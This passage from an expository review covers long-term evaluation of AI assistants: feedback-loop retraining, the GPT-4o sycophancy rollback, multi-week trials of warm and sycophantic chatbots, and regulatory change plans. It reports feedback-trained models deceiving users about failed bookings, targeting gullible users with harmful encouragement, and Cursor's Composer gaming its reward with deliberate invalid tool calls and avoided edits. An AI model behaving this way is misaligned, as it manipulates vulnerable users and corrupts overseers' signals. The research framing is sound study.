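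The researchers tested the assistant with simulated users and with 34 people.

| Comparison | Simulated users | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained assistant against a baseline | Right decision on whether to speak up in 82% of moments, against 14% for the untrained model | Preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons |
| Adding individual adaptation | Timing 10 points better in new situations, which may be chance, and no gain in quality | Higher average ratings on all five questions than a fixed assistant |
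| Length | Up to 500 interactions per persona | 10 storyboard scenes per person |

The simulated and human results agree, but they measure different things. In the test that produced the 62% figure, participants read short illustrated scenes and chose the more appropriate of two replies. The assistant had personalised its reply for an invented character whose history the participants never saw. Their choices show that the reply seemed better in general, which is a weaker result than showing that it suited them personally.

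The test of adaptation came closer, because the assistant used participants' own feedback. One group's assistant adapted after every scene, another's never adapted, and a third's adapted only every other time. The third group's ratings generally fell between those of the other two, and several of its members could tell which replies reflected their feedback. The result is promising, but each group had only about 11 people, and the researchers treat the differences as descriptive.

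As in the customer-service tests, the simulated scores depended heavily on which model played the user. The assistant's timing was right in 87.5% of moments with GPT-4.1, which had also produced the training data, but in 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1. Yet Llama 3.1 gave the assistant the highest quality ratings of the three.

The researchers found no clear decline over 500 simulated interactions, but they describe this as a check of stability in simulation rather than proof of long-term robustness. The human part of the study consisted of ten scenes completed straight after the first test, although the researchers call them "multi-session" interactions. They add that many people don't yet have a settled idea of how a proactive assistant should behave, so even data from real users may reflect early experimentation. They call for longer trials in people's daily lives.

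### Changes outside the script

Benchmark designers deliberately exclude preference changes that users never reveal. Guo and colleagues checked that human readers could infer the indirectly expressed preferences from the conversations, and the readers chose the right option 96% to 98% of the time. This makes the questions fair, since no assistant can follow a preference that has left no evidence. But a real user may start eating fish while asking her assistant only about spreadsheets. A benchmark score doesn't measure how often this happens, and the simplest way to find out is to ask users what they want now.

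Like replay, a fixed history can't show changes caused by the assistant under test. If a user began eating fish because her assistant kept recommending it, a benchmark would still count the next fish recipe as correct. Simulated users with a memory, like those in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, could in principle show such an effect. But raters in that study judged only whether individual preferences were plausible, and nobody compared the personas' changes over time with those of real people.

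Users also adapt to their assistants. Someone whose assistant keeps forgetting that she is vegetarian may learn to write "no meat or fish" in every request. She then gets good recipes from an assistant that would do badly on all these benchmarks.

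## What happens when the system keeps learning from its users?

The system and its users can change each other in ways that testing either one alone would not predict. Earlier test results also go out of date, in some products within hours. The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, although results from fixed tests and a trial with real users had both looked good.

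### Four ways an assistant changes

| What changes | How often | How long an earlier test result stays informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored memory about one user | After any conversation | For new users, until the model changes; for existing users, less with every session |
| Weights, through periodic retraining on user feedback | Every few weeks or months | Until the next update, and then only as a first guess |
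| Weights, through near-continuous reinforcement learning | Every few hours | Hours for the exact version; longer for the training procedure, if the reward and the checks stay the same |
| The whole model, through replacement | Every few months | Until the replacement, and then only as a baseline |

These durations are rough, and they depend on what the test measured. An update that changes an assistant's tone may leave its arithmetic untouched.

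It is easy to overlook memory as a form of learning because the model's weights stay the same. A developer who tests an assistant with an empty memory learns only how it behaves with new users.

Retraining happens often enough to interrupt a long study. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks, so a three-month study would probably have spanned at least one. At its fastest, the coding company Cursor produces a new version every five hours, and at that pace a three-month study could span about 400 updates.

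Old results still have some value after a model is replaced. In OpenAI's replay tests, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted the new model's rates fairly well overall, but did not help predict which rates would change.

### When the model changes the data

Another complication of retraining on feedback is that the feedback depends on the model people were using when they gave it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

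They write *D*(θ) for the data that appear when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average error on *D*(θₜ)

Each new model learns from user preferences that the previous model helped to shape. Suppose an assistant starts with an agreeableness of 0, and users reward a level equal to 1 plus half the level they are used to. Retraining sets the assistant's agreeableness to the level users currently reward.

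| Round | Level of the assistant in use | Level that users reward, and the next assistant's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

A fixed dataset collected in the first round gives a value of 1, however often the developer reuses it. Repeated retraining on new user data approaches 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and each round halves the remaining distance. A simulated user with fixed preferences would also give a value of 1, because the assistant can't change what that user rewards.

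Perdomo and colleagues call an end point like level 2 performatively stable, meaning that further retraining doesn't change the model. At that level the assistant matches its feedback perfectly, so a developer who looks only at the feedback will find nothing to correct. The developer also can't tell from this data whether users would be better off with an assistant at level 1.

The strength of the feedback affects where the assistant settles and whether it settles at all. If users reward *a* + *b* × the current level, the stable point is *a* / (1 − *b*). With *a* = 1, raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the stable point from 2 to 10. At *b* = 1, the level rises by 1 every round and never settles. If users react against the current level, with *b* = −1, the assistant alternates between 1 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes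 in the model, and show that it can fail to settle otherwise. In this example, "weakly enough" means that *b* lies between −1 and 1.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a developer can estimate *b* from three successive versions by dividing the second change by the first. Here the first three levels are 0, 1 and 1.5, so *b* is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and the developer can predict the end point of 2 after two updates.

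The estimate fails if preferences also drift for other reasons. Suppose that *a* rises from 1 to 1.2 before the second update, perhaps because a rival product has made people expect more warmth. The levels are then 0, 1 and 1.7, which gives estimates of 0.7 for *b* and 3.3 for the end point, but the true end point is 2.4. Hardt acknowledges this limit for changing conditions in general. Perdomo and colleagues avoid the issue in their basic theory by assuming that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption excludes a user who, after months of flattery, would react differently to the assistant she started with.

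### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

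Before OpenAI released the update, its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem either, but some were concerned about the change in tone, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to hold back an update that had done well in the tests, and it chose to release it.

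The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

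OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them, and to announce even subtle changes. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

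The A/B test missed the problem even though it involved real users, and its short length was probably not the main reason. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it largely by users' approval. If people approve of flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the test result, so a ten-week A/B test with the same measures might have looked just as good. The testers noticed something in a short trial, and the problem was obvious after two days of general use. The case therefore supports measuring something other than approval more than it supports running longer tests.

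Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers probably also have doubts about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI does not report how often. When testers have only a vague doubt, it may be better to look for its cause than to cancel the release.

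The episode shows at most one cycle of a feedback loop, though it is often cited as an example of one. OpenAI withdrew the update before anybody could see whether users would come to want even more agreement. It is also unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. In its first account, OpenAI described such ratings as a normal part of training, while in its second it described an additional reward signal introduced with this update. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

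### A warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how training on thumbs-up ratings could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked with it and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

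| Setting | What simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | Leave out the drawbacks |
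| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

A model learning to do harm when every user rewards it is not very surprising, although the researchers had expected its safety training to make this harder. Their more important experiment changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It recognised them from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not reveal these traits.

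Standard tests mostly missed the change. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Overall satisfaction could even improve. If 80% of conversations normally get a thumbs-up, and harmful encouragement raises this to 95% among the susceptible 2%, the overall rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. A small study could miss the problem because none of its participants are susceptible. A random sample of 34 people, the size of the human test in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, has about a 50% chance of including no one who is.

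The attempted remedies worked only in part. Adding conventional safety examples improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm very little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather, which is harder to catch.

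Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful replies could earn approval, and they concede that their setup for risky advice was unrealistic. The results therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so with real people. They also provide little evidence about slow influence. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried training over as many as ten, the training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

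Even so, this is a good use of simulation. The researchers knew which users were susceptible and could examine them separately, whereas nobody labels such users in a live product. They could also let training continue until it produced harmful behavior, without hurting anyone. And they identified two important risks before OpenAI encountered them: training on approval rewards excessive agreement, and standard tests can miss it. In its accounts, OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-4o update treated susceptible users differently, so that part of the warning remains unconfirmed in a real product.

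### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer directly on how programmers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor deploys a version, collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Daily Dose of DS, which publishes an online course on reinforcement learning, dates the account to March 2026.

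Cursor trains on real use because it finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers. Because its training cycles are short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained, so the data are less out of date than replayed data.

In an A/B test of one version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. An earlier product, which suggests code as people type, improved more clearly. Cursor reports that a model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users got as much help with fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, because a model can raise it by withholding suggestions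 when it is uncertain.

Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward.

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor now counts them as bad examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

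The second fault became visible as a trend across versions. A fixed test might have missed it, since asking a question is often right and no single reply would look wrong. A rising reward would not have revealed either fault, because both helped the model avoid low rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users who are trying to finish something will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is fairly plausible for coding, since a programmer usually finds out quickly whether the code works, but much less so for a companion chatbot, whose users may be pleased with replies that are bad for them. Even for coding, feedback arrives within an hour of most edits, so the reward can't reflect whether the code becomes hard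 to maintain a year later.

When a system updates this often, researchers can't run a month-long study of each version. They can instead study the training procedure as a whole, or keep some users on a fixed version for comparison.

### Keeping earlier safeguards

A developer who retrains on current preferences also wants to keep safeguards that earlier versions had. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continuous learning in language models, express this goal, which they call continual alignment, as one quantity to minimise:

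total loss = misfit with current preferences + λ × departure from earlier approved behaviour − γ × use of stored past preferences

The last term is optional. If the weight λ is too low, the model may lose safeguards, and if λ is too high, the model can't adapt as its users change.

The agreeableness example shows how this works. Suppose that the developer treats the original level of 0 as the approved behaviour and measures both errors by their squares. Each round then gives:

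new level = (1 + 0.5 × current level) / (1 + λ)

Without a retention term, the level still approaches 2, but it settles at 1 when λ = 0.5 and at 0.4 when λ = 2. Hardt analyses the same formula and proves that retraining settles even when *b* is greater than 1, provided the penalty is strong enough.

However, the developer has to choose the right version as the anchor. If the penalty applies to departures from the previous version rather than the original, the level still approaches 2 for any value of λ. With λ = 1, the first three updates give 0.5, 0.88 and 1.16, so the penalty only slows the drift. Tests that compare each version only with the one before can also miss gradual drift. A decline of 0.1 percentage points per version is too small for most tests to detect, but with a new version every five hours, it would add up to more than three points in a week.

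Retention also limits changes that users have good reason to want. With λ = 1, the student who now needs blunt criticism of her portfolio would get only half the change she asked for, because the formula applies in the same way to her request and to a taste for flattery. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model loses a behaviour it should have kept, from alignment conflict, in which two current norms are incompatible. They find that most methods address only forgetting.

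The forgetting rate, a common measure, has the same limitation. It is the average drop, across tasks, from a model's best earlier score to its final score. If a model refused 95% of dangerous requests in March and 88% in June, the drop on that task is seven points. The measure is useful for safeguards that should never change, but it would also count a deliberate correction of excessive refusals as forgetting.

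One proposal in the survey is to keep safety constraints in frozen parts of the model and let small added modules learn users' preferences. The developer would at least have to decide which behaviours go in each part, but according to Chen and colleagues, no existing method separates safety from helpfulness in this way. They call for dedicated longitudinal evaluations, partly because earlier test data may no longer resemble current use.

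### Approving updates in advance

US medical-device rules offer a practical model for controlling updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device before it makes them. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to accept such plans in a law of December 2022. The current guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

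- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their likely effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Some changes still need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan does not give general permission for a device to keep learning on its own, be put to new uses or have its model replaced without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Manufacturers generally lock the software once regulators have authorised it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that even changes within a plan require controlled testing.

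The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised similar principles in August 2026. The principles limit such plans to changes within the software's original intended use, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers had to use different patients for training and testing, and to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in specific patient groups.

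Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study which found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using the plans.

A similar plan for a chat assistant could name the feedback signals that the developer may train on, the tests that each update must pass and the results that would trigger a rollback. It would also have to require fresh measurements from current users, including some that do not depend on their approval. A fixed set of scans remains a fair test of the next version of scan-reading software because patients' lungs do not change when the software learns to read scans differently, but users of an assistant do respond to it. In the agreeableness example, a fixed test would still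 give 1 while the assistant approached 2.

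## What do experiments lasting weeks find that single sessions miss?

Experiments lasting weeks find that some first impressions fade and that a few effects appear only with repeated use. In the largest of these experiments, people at first found a friendly AI much more engaging than a cold one. After four weeks, most of that difference had gone, but the friendly AI had left people more interested in AI companionship. Other changes that might seem to require long use, such as a greater willingness to confide in an AI, can appear after a single conversation. None of the trials found that the assistant's manner changed people's general well-being.

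### Setting how friendly the AI is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a separate experiment from PRISM-X, which Kirk also led, studied what happens when an AI behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, gradually confides more about itself and shows an interest in the bond. The researchers used activation steering to control how strongly Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, behaved this way. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* also used activation steering, but here each version of the model had a single direction *v* and a fixed strength λ. The researchers learned *v* from about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. Adding *v* makes relationship-seeking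 replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The model is warmest at λ = 1, behaves as usual at λ = 0, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. The median model released in 2025 scores about 0.28 on this scale.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants can override instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner halfway through, for example to "act more like a tool". Models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the AI steadily warmer as λ rose and about as coherent.

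Steering did raise the model's rate of sycophancy on automated tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The main experiment used a narrower range of λ, but the warmer versions of the model probably still flattered people more, so the results can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of flattery.

For the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic (personal well-being or UK policy), an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations, and one of five values of λ. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to them, so differences between the groups are weaker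 evidence than differences within them.

### From 11 points to 4

After each conversation, participants rated the AI on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the gap in session *n* was roughly:

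gap = 11 − (0.17 + 0.19) × (*n* − 1)

This gives 4.2 for session 20. Slightly more than half of the change came from people coming to like the cold versions more, so novelty wearing off doesn't fully explain the result. If the trend stayed linear, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, but it could equally well level off.

People preferred a moderately warm AI (λ = 0.5) to the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Warmth made no detectable difference to how helpful people found the AI. The average gap was 0.2 points, and it did not change significantly over the month.

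The choice of topic produced a clearer reversal. In the first session, people who discussed their personal lives found the AI 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy. This lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so it disappeared after about 12 sessions, and the policy group was about 1.6 points ahead by the end. A study with only one session would have missed this reversal. Over the whole month, people also rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

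Memory had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, although participants noticed it. They scored the AI with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the version without it. Memory may not have affected the other ratings because warmth also creates an impression of being known. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version scored it 13 points higher on this question than those with a cold one.

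### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone with a gambling habit, for example, may feel a stronger urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad people felt that their conversations had finished.

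People with a warm AI were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions of the AI, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. But most of the increase came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant losing the AI for good rather than taking a break until Monday. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the end of the study and not an attachment that had been growing all month.

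Other signs of attachment were mixed. People felt 10 points better understood by a warm AI, but this feeling declined over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. They also relied on a warm AI more and felt more comfortable telling it personal things, though both differences were under 3 points. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on both measures. The gap between personal and policy conversations grew from 7 to 10 points for reliance and from 4 to 9 for comfort with sharing personal things.

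Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also let them choose at the end of the study between leaving straight away and spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after a single session. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness (66 against 36 points), which suggests they weren't just being polite. On average, though, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version.

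The most important result is that people who spent a month with a warm AI then rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had a cold AI, adjusting for their answers at the start. The researchers detected no such difference a month after a single session. They assigned the versions at random, so the 5.8-point difference is good evidence that the AI changed people's preferences, although the change is small and measures only what people said they were likely to do.

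Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, or roughly 25% against 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too. "Dependency" also seems a strong word for a change in ratings over four weeks.

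### What a one-session test would have recommended

A developer who had run only the first session would have chosen a relationship-seeking assistant, probably a moderately warm one. If the goal was engagement, that was still the right choice in session 20. As with many of the simulated users described earlier, the short test ranked the assistants correctly but gave the wrong size for the difference between them.

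The size of the gain in engagingness matters when warmth also has a downside. Suppose a developer would accept the extra attachment only if warmth added at least 5 points of engagingness. The developer would then choose the warm assistant based on the first session but the cold one based on the twentieth. A one-session test would also have understated the downside, because the greater interest in future AI companionship didn't appear after a single session.

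Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI models are becoming friendlier, since developers usually train them on preferences that people express after one exchange. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point per year on a ten-point scale. The explanation is plausible because the experiment shows that relationship-seeking behaviour scores well in short tests, but developers may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

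### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, who had earlier called for tests of harms that build up over many exchanges, has since run one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups for three weeks. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that agreed with the user, another to a neutral version that presented several perspectives, and a third to a challenging version that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. The fourth group had no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

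The researchers named four main outcomes in advance, and only one differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (Cohen's *d* = 0.19). With an effect of this size, a random person from the sycophantic group would lean further towards AI than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

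Participants with the sycophantic AI showed no significant difference on the other three outcomes: how well understood they felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how highly they rated themselves compared with the average person.

People with the sycophantic AI were, however, slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues planned this comparison as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The researchers suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends, because those with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

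Another explanation is that an AI that always takes the user's side makes friends and partners look worse. The team tested this with 1,099 different participants and found that a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more. But each participant had only one conversation, so the test can't rule out resentment that builds up over three weeks.

The topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations in which users had done something questionable or were considering it, because flattering and neutral responses differ most there. But the AI kept no memory between conversations, and an assistant with memory might have had more influence.

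The participants in this trial never chose between the assistants, but the researchers gave that choice to 500 other people, who exchanged three messages with each of the three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This one-session test favoured the assistant that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives over three weeks.

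### One trial in three papers

Three papers report on a month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, and they are easy to mistake for separate studies.

- Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, give the main results.
- *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines the trial with a separate analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.
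- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial as the last of its four studies, to find out whether daily use makes people more inclined to confide in AI.

All three papers describe the same 981 people over the same 28 days, so they count as one sample, and agreement between them is not replication.

In a study by Fang and colleagues, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They found that neither the mode nor the type of topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

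They did find that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but participants chose how much extra time to spend on it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but people feeling lonely during the trial may also have talked to ChatGPT more. Mitchell and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such conversations can increase loneliness. It can't show this, because everyone in it used ChatGPT and the amount of use was not randomly assigned.

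The results for voice have a similar problem. Phang and colleagues report that the voice versions were associated with better well-being after adjusting for time spent. But the version may have influenced how long people talked. If it did, text and voice users who spent equal time may be different kinds of people, and comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment.

Shi and colleagues asked participants before and after the trial whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could pick more than one option.

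| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The trial had no group without AI, but the impersonal group serves as a partial control. If the news or a general trend had made people keener on AI, that group should have changed too. Compared with the impersonal group, both other groups had a significantly larger increase in choosing AI, but only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human.

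The starting figures call for some caution, because the personal group was already 11 points more inclined to choose AI than the impersonal group. With about 327 people per group, random assignment would produce a difference this large well under 1% of the time. One possible cause is dropout. The final analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers did adjust for each person's initial choice. The personal group's further rise also supports the finding, since a group that starts high by chance should tend to fall back. The finding is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

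### The trials side by side

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | MIT–OpenAI trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Four weeks, 20 conversations | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Four weeks, daily conversations |
| People | 2,028 enrolled | 1,364 | 2,539 enrolled, 981 analysed |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B, steered | GPT-4o, with three sets of instructions | ChatGPT with GPT-4o |
| Use | Assigned, 5–10 minutes | Assigned, 7–20 turns | At least 5 minutes, then free |
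| Topics | Chosen from a menu of 25 | Chosen from a list of 16 | Set by the researchers in two groups, free in one |
| Comparison without repeated use | 1,506 people with one session, not randomly assigned | A group with no AI, randomly assigned | None |
| Main outcomes | Liking, attachment, future companionship, psychosocial health | Whom people ask for advice, feeling understood by people, humility, self-image | Loneliness, time with people, dependence, problematic use, whom people confide in |
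| Attrition | 10% did not reach the last session | 16% with AI, 10% without | 61% of those enrolled left or were excluded |

The attrition figures are not fully comparable because the MIT–OpenAI team excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or sent too few messages, while Ibrahim and colleagues kept people with missing data in the analysis.

Several findings could only emerge over repeated sessions. The warm AI became less appealing with time. People with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral AI. Changing people's beliefs about AI in general also seems to take repeated use. After a month, people who used a warm AI rated the idea that AI systems are actually conscious 4.9 points higher out of 100 than people who used a cold AI. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference after a single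 session.

Other effects appeared much sooner. Participants with a warm AI saw it as 14 points more like a friend than a tool, one of the largest effects in the experiment. This difference was present in the first weekly survey and stayed about the same. The shift towards confiding in AI can also appear within minutes. In two of their other experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The month-long trial showed that the preference also shifts over weeks of use, and when the human option can be a friend.

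Ibrahim and colleagues also found an early sign of what happened in their longer trial. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). So researchers can detect early signs of such an effect by asking a well-chosen question after one session, but would miss them if they asked only the usual question of which assistant people prefer.

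### The missing effect on well-being

A month of daily conversations might be expected to show whether a warm AI relieves loneliness or makes people depressed. Kirk and colleagues combined established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction.

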